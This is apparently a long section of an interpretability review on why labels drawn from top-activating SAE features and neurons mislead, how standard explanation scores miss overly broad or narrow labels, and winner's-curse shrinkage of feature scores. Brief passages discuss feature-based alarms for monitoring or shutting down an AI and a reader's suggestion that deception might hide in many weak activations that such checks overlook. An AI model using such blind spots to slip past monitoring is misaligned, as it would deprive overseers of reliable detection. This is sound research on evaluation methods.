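For CelebA, O'Mahony and colleagues selected 3,839 training images with outputs near zero. These were 2.4 percent of the training set but included 55 percent of the images the classifier got wrong. After removing images with doubtful labels, they grouped the rest into three clusters and looked at 50 images from each. Images in two clusters were understandably hard to classify, with odd lighting or hair between blonde and brown. The third cluster showed clearly blonde people with short hair, large chins or other features associated with men. They retrained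 the classifier's final layer on this cluster, along with some randomly chosen images so that it would not get worse on other images.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on the worst group | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 68.4% | 98.1% |
| Waterbirds | With mid-range images | 87.8% | 97.3% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 47.8% | 95.4% |
| CelebA | With mid-range images | 85.5% | 90.9% |

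The gains for the worst group are large, though mean accuracy on CelebA fell by 4.5 points. Restricting the search to the middle of the range was essential, because clustering the whole CelebA training set did not reveal the shortcut. Human judgement also mattered, since retraining on a randomly chosen cluster did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. The method may not carry over to SAE features. A classifier output near zero indicates uncertainty between two answers, so it is a sensible place to look for mistakes, but a mid-range SAE activation does not indicate uncertainty in the same way.

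### How much do weak activations matter?

The usual defence of top examples is that strong activations affect the model more, so a label that fits them covers the activations that matter most. Both Anthropic papers make this argument. But weak activations may have a larger total effect because there are so many of them, even if each one has less effect than a strong one.

If activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the share *q* that lies above a threshold *t* contributes q(1 + t) of the summed activation and q(1 + t + t²/2) of the summed squares. The table compares these shares with the effects that Oikarinen and Weng measured by switching off neurons in ResNet-50.

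| Strongest cases | Share of summed activation | Share of summed squares | Measured share of effect in ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.27% | 1.3% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 9.8% | 25% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 33% | 60% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 85% | 97% | 77% |

The measured effects are close to the shares of summed activation, except that the weaker half of the images matters more than the formula predicts. Some of this agreement is probably luck, because real neurons' activations may not be exponentially distributed and averaging hides the rise in concentration with depth. Still, the measurements show that in this network, weighting by squared activation would greatly exaggerate the importance of the top images.

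A short list of top examples does not make up most of the total under any of these weightings. The top 40 examples of an average SAE feature are about 1 percent of its firings in ten million tokens. If its activations were exponentially distributed, those 40 would make up 6 percent of the summed activation and 17 percent of the summed squared activation.

The case for ignoring weak activations is stronger for language models, at least for neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a modern model barely raised its loss. Templeton and colleagues note that setting an SAE's weakest activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. If weak activations are mostly interference, ignoring them does little harm and makes the labels more accurate.

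But "weak" can describe a wide range of activations. When Bricken and colleagues switched off the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text even where the feature had been only half as active as in its strongest examples, though the effect was smaller there. Their model had one layer, so a feature acts almost directly on the output, and they could therefore argue that effects grow with activation. They acknowledge that for deeper models this claim rests on conjecture and heuristic arguments.

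A reader's comment under the online critique suggests that a model might also represent something like deception through weak activations of several features at once. Suppose ten features with similar directions each have an activation of 1. Their combined effect on the model is about the same as that of one feature with an activation of 10, but the squares of their activations sum to 10 instead of 100. Weighting by squares, or zeroing weak activations one feature at a time, would therefore make the combination look unimportant. No experiment described here tests for such combinations, although switching off all weak activations together, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons, would reveal any large effect on loss.

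The right weighting therefore depends on the question. Counting each firing once is right for describing what a typical firing is about. Summed and squared activation suit questions about influence and reconstruction, as in the A/B example. Measured effect is the best guide to what the model relies on, but it requires switching the unit off across many inputs, and it covers only the outputs the researcher chose to measure.

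### Where top examples are enough

Top examples are a good basis for predicting what happens when a feature is very active. The clearest evidence comes from steering, in which researchers hold a feature at a chosen value while the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Raising the transport feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The team had interpreted these features from text that activated them and steered the model on text that did not, so this was a real test of the labels. But the steered values were far above any natural activation, so the results provide no evidence about what the features do at ordinary levels.

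Labels based on the text that activates a neuron do not always predict the neuron's effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations by intervening on the neurons that the explanations picked out. On most tasks, this had about as much effect as intervening on randomly chosen neurons. Explanations about numbers did better than random choice, but much worse than choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the target pattern.

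Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. It fires in contexts where such words are likely to come next. Those contexts have no other simple description, and the feature's ordinary explanation had a detection score of only 0.6. The researchers also scored explanations by how well they described the effects of steering, and features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure. A wider sample of inputs would not help much with a feature like the reputation one, but a list of the tokens it promotes might explain it immediately.

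Top examples can also be enough for an alarm that goes off only at high activations. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variable names and division by zero. According to the online critique, if this feature were used to shut down an AI that makes too many errors, weak activations on other text would cause false alarms, while a higher threshold would miss real errors. This trade-off is severe for the A/B feature. If an alarm for pattern B were set at an activation of 10, 89 percent of its alarms would be correct, as the top examples suggest, but it would catch fewer than 4 percent of the cases of B. Lowering the threshold to 3.6 would catch 30 percent, but nine out of ten alarms would be false.

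Top examples are least useful for predicting what happens when researchers remove a feature, because that removes its weak activations too. Someone who had labelled the A/B feature "B" would expect its removal to cause changes in 1,000 places, but it would cause them in 100,000. To limit the damage, Haider and colleagues propose intervening only when a neuron's activation falls within a range assigned to the concept. They centre the range on the neuron's mean activation on text about the concept and use the standard deviation to set its width. A wider range covers more of the concept's cases but is more likely to include activations that belong to something else.

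## Do the usual scores reveal the error?

The usual scores usually do not reveal the error. Many test an explanation on the same kind of strong activations used to write it, so an explanation that fits only the top examples can still score well. Others sample more widely but hardly penalise an explanation for being too broad.

### Simulation on top-and-random text

When Bills and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons on random text, the scores were low, especially in later layers. Bau Lab describes the scores on a mix of top examples and random text as more encouraging, and gives two reasons for using the mix. The first is that neurons rarely activate, so random text contains few activations to predict. The second is that a neuron with several unrelated functions may have no short explanation, and Bills and colleagues wanted to know whether their method would work if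 researchers solved that problem.

The first reason applies even more to SAE features. If a feature fires on one token in 2,600, there is about a 78 percent chance that it never fires in ten random passages of 64 tokens, and then the correlation can't be computed. Adding top examples guarantees some activations in every test with little extra computation.

The second reason is that the test deliberately covers only what a neuron does at its strongest. Bills and colleagues found over 1,000 neurons with explanations scoring at least 0.8, which they described as accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". They also warned that a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

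The A/B feature shows how misleading such a score can be. Pattern A makes up 99 percent of its firings, but the rare pattern B has the longer tail. Suppose the feature fires whenever either pattern occurs, and a test uses the 25 tokens that activate it most strongly, about 24 of which show B, and 25 random tokens, on which it is almost certainly inactive. The scorer predicts 1 where the text fits the explanation and 0 elsewhere. The table compares the resulting correlations with those over every token in the corpus.

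| Explanation | Correlation on top-and-random tokens | Correlation on every token |
|---|---|---|
| "B" | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| "A" | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| "A or B" | 0.96 | 0.69 |

On the mixed test, "B" scores far above "A" and almost as high as the complete explanation. A scorer that could only distinguish the top half of the test from the random half would also get 0.96. An explanation can therefore score very well without predicting any of the differences among the feature's activations.

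### Too broad or too narrow

An explanation is in effect a rule for predicting when a feature fires. Its *recall* is the share of firings that fit the explanation, which equals purity. Its *precision* is the share of inputs that fit the explanation and make the feature fire, out of all inputs that fit it. This equals the feature's sensitivity to the named property.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a corpus contains "stop" 10,000 times, 600 of them after "don't" and 400 after "won't" (the counts are invented).

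| Explanation | Fits and fires | Fits but doesn't fire | Fires but doesn't fit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 10% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 600 | 0 | 400 | 100% | 60% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

EleutherAI considers simulation scoring biased towards recall. The broad explanation, "stop", makes 9,000 wrong predictions in this corpus, but a test on a few dozen random passages would rarely include any of them, because those passages might not contain the word at all.

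Researchers also often show people a unit's top examples and ask whether the explanation fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this procedure measures only recall, and only on the strongest firings. If the top 40 examples of the "stop" feature all contain "don't stop", each of the three explanations fits all 40 and gets a perfect score. The raters never see the 400 firings after "won't", which the narrow explanation misses, or the 9,000 other uses of "stop", where the broad explanation is wrong. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most existing human evaluations use this design.

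One reason is cost. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that paying people to label 50,000 images for one neuron-explanation pair costs about $600, so evaluating a few thousand neurons could cost around $1 million.

### Which scores notice a wrong explanation?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring formulas by damaging correct explanations. They started with a unit whose best-fitting concept they knew, and with labels marking which inputs contain that concept. In the missing-labels test, they deleted a random half of the labels, which makes the explanation too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added as many false labels as there were true ones, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests, and they counted any fall of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

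A formula passed if it detected the damage for more than 90 percent of units in both tests, on real units from vision and language models and on simulated ideal ones. Five formulas passed, eleven failed and two were borderline. The table gives results on real units for ten of the eighteen.

| Score | Noticed missing labels | Noticed extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
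| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails |
| AUC (chance that an active input outranks an inactive one) | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
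| AUPRC (precision averaged over cut-offs) | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |

Most of the failures occur because the concept is rare. For simulated concepts present in more than a tenth of inputs, every score except recall detected the extra labels. If a concept is present in one input in 2,600, doubling its labels changes only one prediction in 2,600 and lowers accuracy by 0.0004.

The detection score has the same weakness, because its even split between activating and non-activating passages makes it a form of balanced accuracy. Suppose an explanation fits every activating passage and an equal number of others, so that half of the passages it fits are false alarms. If the feature is active in one passage in 80, the false alarms make up only 1 in 79 of the non-activating passages, and the expected score drops from 1 to 0.994. With 100 randomly chosen non-activating passages, about 28 percent of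 tests would contain no false alarms. Detection does test weaker activations, but it is a very poor measure of precision.

The error introduced by the missing-labels test is also easier to detect than the one top examples create. The test deletes labels at random, so the damaged explanation fails as often on the strongest inputs as on the weakest, and even a rating of the top examples will fall. An explanation written from top examples mostly misses weaker firings, which such a rating does not include. Recall's 98.7 percent on the test therefore does not show that recall would detect this error. Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

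The second experiment tested how well each formula ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. It used units with known functions, such as the final-layer neurons of an image classifier, each trained to respond to one class. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation over all inputs scored highest, at 0.88. Correlation on top-and-random inputs scored only 0.66, slightly below plain recall at 0.67.

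An earlier paper, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated each of GPT-4's explanations as a claim that the neuron fires on all text that fits the explanation and on no other text. It found that explanations with very high top-and-random scores had fairly low F1 scores. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampling, since a test made up largely of top examples behaves much like recall.

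### Four measures that disagree

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures of how well a description matches a feature. For *clarity*, a language model writes text to fit the description, and the score is how reliably this text activates the feature more than ordinary text does. For *responsiveness*, a model rates how clearly real sentences express the concept, and the score is how reliably the clear cases activate the feature more than sentences without it. *Purity* uses the same ratings but penalises strong activations on sentences that don't express the concept. It averages over all activation cut-offs, so it differs from the share of firings that fit the description. *Faithfulness* is the largest increase in text about the concept that researchers can produce by changing the feature's activation while the model that contains it writes.

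One feature activates on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description refers only to "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high, because sentences that strongly activate the feature do contain the word. Clarity is low, because newly written sentences about belts mostly fail to activate it. Of these measures, only clarity starts from the description, so only clarity finds inputs that fit the description but don't activate the feature. Another feature's description captures its main concept, but low purity reveals that the feature also responds to other things.

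Puri and colleagues then checked whether simulation scores pick out good descriptions. They sampled 1,000 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with published descriptions and simulation scores. The 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores scored only slightly higher on clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and lower on purity. New descriptions from their own pipeline scored slightly lower on clarity but much higher on responsiveness and purity. They attribute the difference to the original explainer, which its developers had fine-tuned on descriptions that scored well in simulation.

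Which units and description methods score best also depends on the measure. In Gemma 2 2B, descriptions of neurons had higher average clarity than descriptions of SAE features (0.67 against 0.57) but lower purity (0.61 against 0.69). Of the four description methods compared, the one based on the words a feature promotes in the output had the highest faithfulness (0.29, against 0.21 for the one based on top examples) but the lowest clarity (0.38 against 0.57).

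FADE samples more widely than a top-examples rating, but very sparse features remain a problem. The model rates 500 sentences, with 50 from the top and 450 split equally among four percentile ranges (0–50, 50–75, 75–95 and 95–100). The dataset's sentences average 26 tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in 2,600 would be active in about 1 percent of them. About 22 of the 450 sentences would contain an activation, less than half the number taken from the top. Puri and colleagues used smaller SAEs whose features fire more often, so their samples included more weak activations.

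### Can people predict what a unit does?

Another test of examples is whether they help people predict a unit's response to a new image. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people nine reference images for a unit in an image classifier. They then showed two copies of another image, each with a square patch covering a different area, and asked which copy activated the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

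People were right 68 percent of the time with synthetic images made by activation maximisation, 66 to 67 percent with the other reference images, which included the strongest natural images, and 60 percent with no reference images. The synthetic images therefore had no clear advantage over the other references. The covered images also came from the unit's strongest activations, and the researchers placed the patches where they reduced the activation most and least. The experiment therefore measures how well people understand a unit's extreme responses, and even for those, reference images raised accuracy by only 6 to 8 points.

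In a follow-up, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on nine vision models. People were asked which of two new images activated a unit more strongly. As references, they saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. With natural images as references, they were right about 80 percent of the time. In this version, the strongly activating references came from the unit's 180 strongest images out of roughly a million, and the more activating test image came from the next 20, so both were in the strongest 0.02 percent.

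The researchers repeated the experiment for two models with the same references but less extreme test images, from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell close to chance. People did not reliably predict the same units best in the harder versions as in the easy one, so scores on the most extreme images were a poor guide to which units people understood more generally.

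Misleading references may not explain the whole drop, because less extreme test images have activations that are closer together, which makes choosing between them harder even for somebody who understands the unit perfectly. Zimmermann and colleagues thought it unlikely that the references and the harder test images might reflect different behaviours of the unit, because activations tapered off smoothly from a single peak. But the A/B feature's activations taper off in the same way, and its top examples are nearly all B while the rest are nearly all A. Giving some participants references from the 99th percentile would help separate the two causes. If their accuracy on images from that percentile recovered, the extreme references would have caused at least part of the drop.

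### Held-out examples from the same tail

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and scored 17,455 SAE features for clarity. Clarity here means how visually similar a feature's top images are to one another, and is unrelated to FADE's measure. Most features scored low. Clarity correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the features activated on their top 20 images, and more weakly with how often they fired. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that features with higher activations tend to be more interpretable.

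Both numbers in that correlation describe the top of the distribution. A tight cluster of similar images at the far end of a direction would raise both, however the feature behaved elsewhere. The study excluded features with fewer than 20 activations. For a feature with 20 activations, the top 20 images include every image that activates it, but for a feature with 20,000, they are only a thousandth of those images. The correlation is good evidence that strongly activating features have more coherent top images, but it doesn't show whether the rest of their activations are coherent.

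Neuroscientists call a related mistake circular analysis or double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) analysed brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the scans to select voxels, small volumes of the brain, that responded differently between conditions. Then they trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90 percent accuracy.

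The same analysis did equally well on random numbers. The researchers had separated the training data from the test data cleanly, but they had already used the test data in choosing the voxels. When they chose voxels without it, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75 percent for the type of object, which remained significant. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42 percent contained at least one analysis with this kind of flaw, though Kriegeskorte and colleagues do not think all of those papers' main claims are wrong.

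Oikarinen and colleagues advise researchers to score explanations on different data from the data used to write them. This prevents an explanation from scoring well because of quirks in particular passages, but it does not help if both sets come from the same tail. Suppose a researcher labels the A/B feature from 20 of its top 40 examples and tests the label on the other 20. The label "B" will fit about 18 of them, and about as many of the top examples from a fresh corpus of the same size, but it will fit only 1 in 100 randomly chosen firings.

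Independent data revealed the brain-scan error because the error came from noise. The A/B feature has no noise, so we can show that its label fails on the other firings only by testing it on examples chosen by a different rule.

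## Do high-scoring features keep their scores on a fresh sample?

Features that score exceptionally well usually score closer to the average on a fresh sample, and the drop can be large if each score comes from only a few passages. Psychologists and geneticists have measured the same kind of drop in published findings. The genetic studies also show how to separate the part of the drop caused by selection from the rest.

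### Replication in psychology and genetics

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. The average effect size, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. Of the 97 positive original results, 35 were statistically significant the second time. About 89 would have been significant if the original effect sizes had been accurate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers and found a similar fall, from a median correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

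Much of this fall is probably the winner's curse, because journals prefer positive results. The Collaboration's teams fixed their analysis plans in advance and reported every result, so their estimates do not have this bias. But the replications may have differed from the originals in participants, setting or procedure, and the Collaboration could not tell how much of the fall those differences caused.

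Geneticists can separate the causes more clearly when they follow up the strongest results of their scans, because they can calculate from the sample sizes how noisy each estimate is. In a psoriasis example from *The projack*, ten of the most significant variants had weaker links to the disease in a larger follow-up study, although the largest original estimate shrank comparatively little.

Palmer and Pe’er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability*, checked 1,652 genetic associations from 100 papers. Based on the original estimates, 90.7 percent should have replicated, but only 48 percent did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 53.8 percent, so selection accounts for about 37 points of the 43-point gap. The rest arose because some follow-up studies used people of a different ancestry and many papers overstated how many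 people they had tested for each variant. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected prediction was 458 replications, and the actual number was 457.

Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, analysed the same 100 papers with a simple model. Each variant's score is the sum of a true effect and noise, on a scale where the noise has a variance of 1. If the true effects have variance σ² and the two studies are equally large, then

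expected follow-up score = σ² / (σ² + 1) × original score

The fraction is the share of the variance that comes from true effects, just as λ was the concept's share of the variance in an activation. Zou and colleagues then added a term for differences between studies. Their model predicted 973 replications out of 1,652 when it corrected only for selection. Adding the term lowered the prediction to 762, close to the 726 they counted.

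### Scoring the same features again

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues (2026) tested whether feature scores hold up better. They used SAEs for the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 randomly chosen features per experiment. Google's Gemini Flash normally wrote each explanation from ten 32-token passages, and it always did the scoring. The four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and the version of purity that Puri and colleagues use.

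They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the corpus, which was the Pile, C4 (another collection of web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the draw, meaning which ten passages they picked at random from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly, with five draws per feature
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation

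To measure consistency they used the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time, and an ICC of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict how the feature will compare with others next time. By convention, 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same feature differ as much as scores for different features.

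| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | Pythia-160M | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Draw | Apertus-8B | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Corpus | Pythia-160M | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Corpus | Apertus-8B | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Explainer | Pythia-160M | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Explainer | Apertus-8B | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
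| Wording | Pythia-160M | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
| Wording | Apertus-8B | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Rewording an explanation made little difference to simulation or detection scores. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could exaggerate the agreement, but both ICCs stayed near 0.8 or above on Pythia when GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead. Drawing new passages, however, left fuzzing scores with poor consistency and the other scores with almost none. Fuzzing scores also averaged only about 0.54 on Pythia and 0.52 on Apertus, barely better than guessing.

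Low consistency between corpora is harder to interpret, because some features are specific to one kind of text, like the Arabic feature. One Pythia feature got explanations about bacteria and disease on three of the corpora and about computer viruses on GitHub code. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, so it may respond to a broader idea of infection. Specialisation is a less convincing explanation for low consistency between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 no more than expected by chance.

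### Which features come out on top

Researchers who want the best features care about the top of the ranking. *Top-k overlap* takes the *k* highest-scoring features from each of two runs and divides the number on both lists by the number on at least one. Van der Ben and colleagues report it as a multiple of the overlap expected by chance, which is k/(2N − k) for *N* features.

For detection on Pythia, the top tens of two draws shared only about 0.8 features on average. That is 2.1 times chance, since two random lists of ten from 239 features would share about 0.4. On Apertus, the top tens shared about 0.6 features, exactly what chance would give. When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten features stayed on the list.

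Some of the turnover comes from how coarse the detection score is. The test uses ten activating passages and ten others, so changing the verdict on one passage moves the score by 0.05, nearly one standard deviation of the scores in these runs. Many features must tie near tenth place, so which features make the list depends partly on how the researchers break ties.

Average detection scores do not reveal this. Across the five draws, the average stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 on Pythia and between 0.599 and 0.604 on Apertus. Comparing only the averages would make the test seem highly repeatable.

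For simulation and purity, even the averages were unstable. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, and average purity ranged from 0.30 to 0.62. Averages over 239 features should barely change if each feature's examples are drawn independently. The draws also ranked in the same order on both models, so something common to all features probably changed from draw to draw. For instance, the same random numbers may have picked the same positions in every feature's top 100.

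The ICC for draws counts such a shift as noise, although a shift that affects all features equally does not change which ones score highest. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing the shift would raise the four simulation and purity figures only to between 0.01 and 0.12, which is still very poor consistency.

Comparing the explanations does not reveal the problem either. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical explanations about algebraic equations and variables. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore conclude that the noise comes from the passages used for testing.

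### What the draws leave out

Every draw came from a feature's 100 strongest passages, so the experiment does not show how scores would change on a sample from the whole activation distribution. Even within the top 100, the strongest passages seem to be unusually easy. On Pythia, simulation scores averaged 0.71 in the Pile run that used each feature's ten strongest passages and 0.19 across the five draws. Detection scores averaged 0.66 and 0.62, respectively. The comparison is rough because the runs used different random sets of features.

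The pools were probably also uneven. In the Pile run, only 143 of the 258 active Pythia features had at least ten activating passages. If the features in the draws were similar, many of their pools either had far fewer than 100 passages or included passages that didn't activate the feature.

The study covers one layer in each model, one scorer and at most 267 features per condition. Other layers or scorers could give different results.

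### The ICC as a shrinkage factor

The ICC can also predict how far an unusually high score should fall. Suppose each score is the sum of the overall mean, a lasting part *f* that belongs to the feature, and noise *e* that is new in every draw. The ICC is then the share of the variance that comes from *f*, and regression to the mean gives

expected new score = mean + ICC × (old score − mean)

This is the same rule that Zou and colleagues use for genetic variants, except that the mean need not be zero and the noise can have any variance.

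Take a feature with a detection score of 0.95, a mean of 0.67 and the ICC of 0.178 from Pythia:

0.67 + 0.178 × (0.95 − 0.67) = 0.72

More than four-fifths of the feature's apparent advantage would disappear. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ICC, 0.126 to 0.232, gives expected scores between 0.71 and 0.73. This calculation is only an illustration, and Van der Ben and colleagues do not make it. It uses a mean of 0.67, which is typical of their corpus runs. With the mean of 0.62 from the draws, the expected new score would be 0.68. A score of 0.95 would also be about six standard deviations above 0.62, so applying the formula to it means extrapolating well beyond most of the data.

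The formula assumes that the second test is like the first and that the mean does not change. If the new passages activate the feature more weakly, scores may fall further because the explanation fits weaker activations less well. The ICC across these draws does not measure that loss.

The formula also assumes equal noise for every feature and a straight-line relationship, which holds if *f* and *e* are normally distributed. In practice, a few features may be truly exceptional, perhaps because they respond to a single word. A very high score is then more trustworthy than the formula implies. The psoriasis variant whose estimate was largest and shrank little may be a similar case.

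The factor of 0.178 applies to a test with 20 passages. If all the noise comes from the choice of passages, a test with *m* times as many has an ICC of

m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

With 200 passages, as in Paulo and colleagues' detection test, the ICC rises from 0.178 to 0.68. Shrinkage in their study may have been even weaker, because their features differed more. The spread of their fuzzing scores for explanations from top examples implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 if the scores are roughly normal, compared with a standard error of about 0.03. Noise from the test passages would then account for about 5 percent of the variance, and a feature that scored 0.95 should score about 0.94 on new passages. Giving the explainer new examples as well would add some noise. Researchers therefore need to estimate the ICC for their own test to predict how far its best scores should fall.

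### Papers that display their best features

Suppose a researcher scores 239 Pythia features on one of these draws and displays the ten with the highest detection scores. If scores are roughly normal, those ten will average about 0.74, compared with 0.62 for all 239. The formula predicts an average of only 0.64 for the same ten on the next draw. Based on the overlap between draws, about nine of them will drop out of the top ten.

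This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to use those ten features, for example to steer a model or monitor its behaviour. It does not affect an average over randomly chosen features, since nobody selected them for their scores. Researchers can also still claim that a model contains at least one feature of a certain kind, provided that the feature passes a test on new passages. The simplest correction for the inflated scores is to choose features on one sample and report their scores from another.

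Comparing the best features from two papers is even harder, because they may have used different corpora, samples or explainers. Van der Ben and colleagues estimate that these choices and the wording together accounted for more of the variation in every score than SAE type did.

Researchers also choose features to display because they look clear, as with the four easily described features that Templeton and colleagues studied, which include the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Testing them on new passages would not correct this selection, because a feature chosen for being easy to describe will probably still be easy to describe on fresh text, and it will still be unlike most other features. Showing randomly chosen features beside it would give readers a better idea of what is typical.

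### When retraining changes the features

Everything so far concerns repeated scores for the same features in the same SAE. If researchers retrain the SAE with a different random seed, some of the features may not reappear. A feature can therefore have a repeatable score without appearing in every SAE, or appear in every SAE with a very noisy score.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measure consistency by pairing each feature in one SAE with a feature in another so that the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, is as high as possible. TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations for each input, reached about 0.80. Earlier work on standard SAEs, using a different measure, had sometimes found an overlap as low as 30 percent. Song and colleagues argue that a suitable design can make features much more consistent.

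In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds and followed individual features across them. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none.

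The stable features had higher detection scores, which suggests that the scores contain some real information about features despite their noise. Stable features also fired more often, on 0.44 percent of tokens compared with 0.18 percent, which could explain part of the difference in scores. Explanations of unstable features described spelling more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of explanations of stable features.

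An unstable feature may still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in different SAEs had different individual directions but occupied much the same region of the model's vector space. Rescoring a feature on new text cannot show whether its direction is specific to one SAE. To check that, researchers have to train another SAE and look for the feature there.

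## Which corrections for the winner's curse apply to features?

For most features, the best correction is to score the chosen feature again on fresh passages. Other methods estimate the overstatement from the original scores alone, which is useful when new scores are expensive, as with human raters, or when a feature fires too rarely to supply more passages. Statisticians developed these methods mainly for gene variants and experiments, and the studies comparing them do not use feature scores, so applying them to features is a proposal.

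### Shrinking the best of 200 scores

Suppose a researcher scores 200 features on 100 examples each, and a feature's score is the share of examples that the scorer gets right. The features' true scores, which they would get on unlimited examples, have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so their variance is 0.0064. A score from 100 examples also has a noise variance of about 0.70 × 0.30 / 100 = 0.0021. The shrinkage factor is the share of the total variance that comes from true differences, like the ICC:

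0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0021) = 0.75

The observed scores have a standard deviation of √0.0085, or 0.092. The highest of 200 normal draws is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the best observed score will be about 0.95. The shrunken estimate for that feature is

0.70 + 0.75 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.89

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of examples.

| Examples per feature | Shrinkage factor | Best observed score | Shrunken estimate | Overstatement |
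|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.063 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.017 |
| 1,600 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.004 |

With 400 examples each, the winning score is lower but the winning feature is better, because the choice depends less on luck. Using four times as many examples reduces the overstatement by almost three-quarters here, but would only halve it if all 200 features were equally good.

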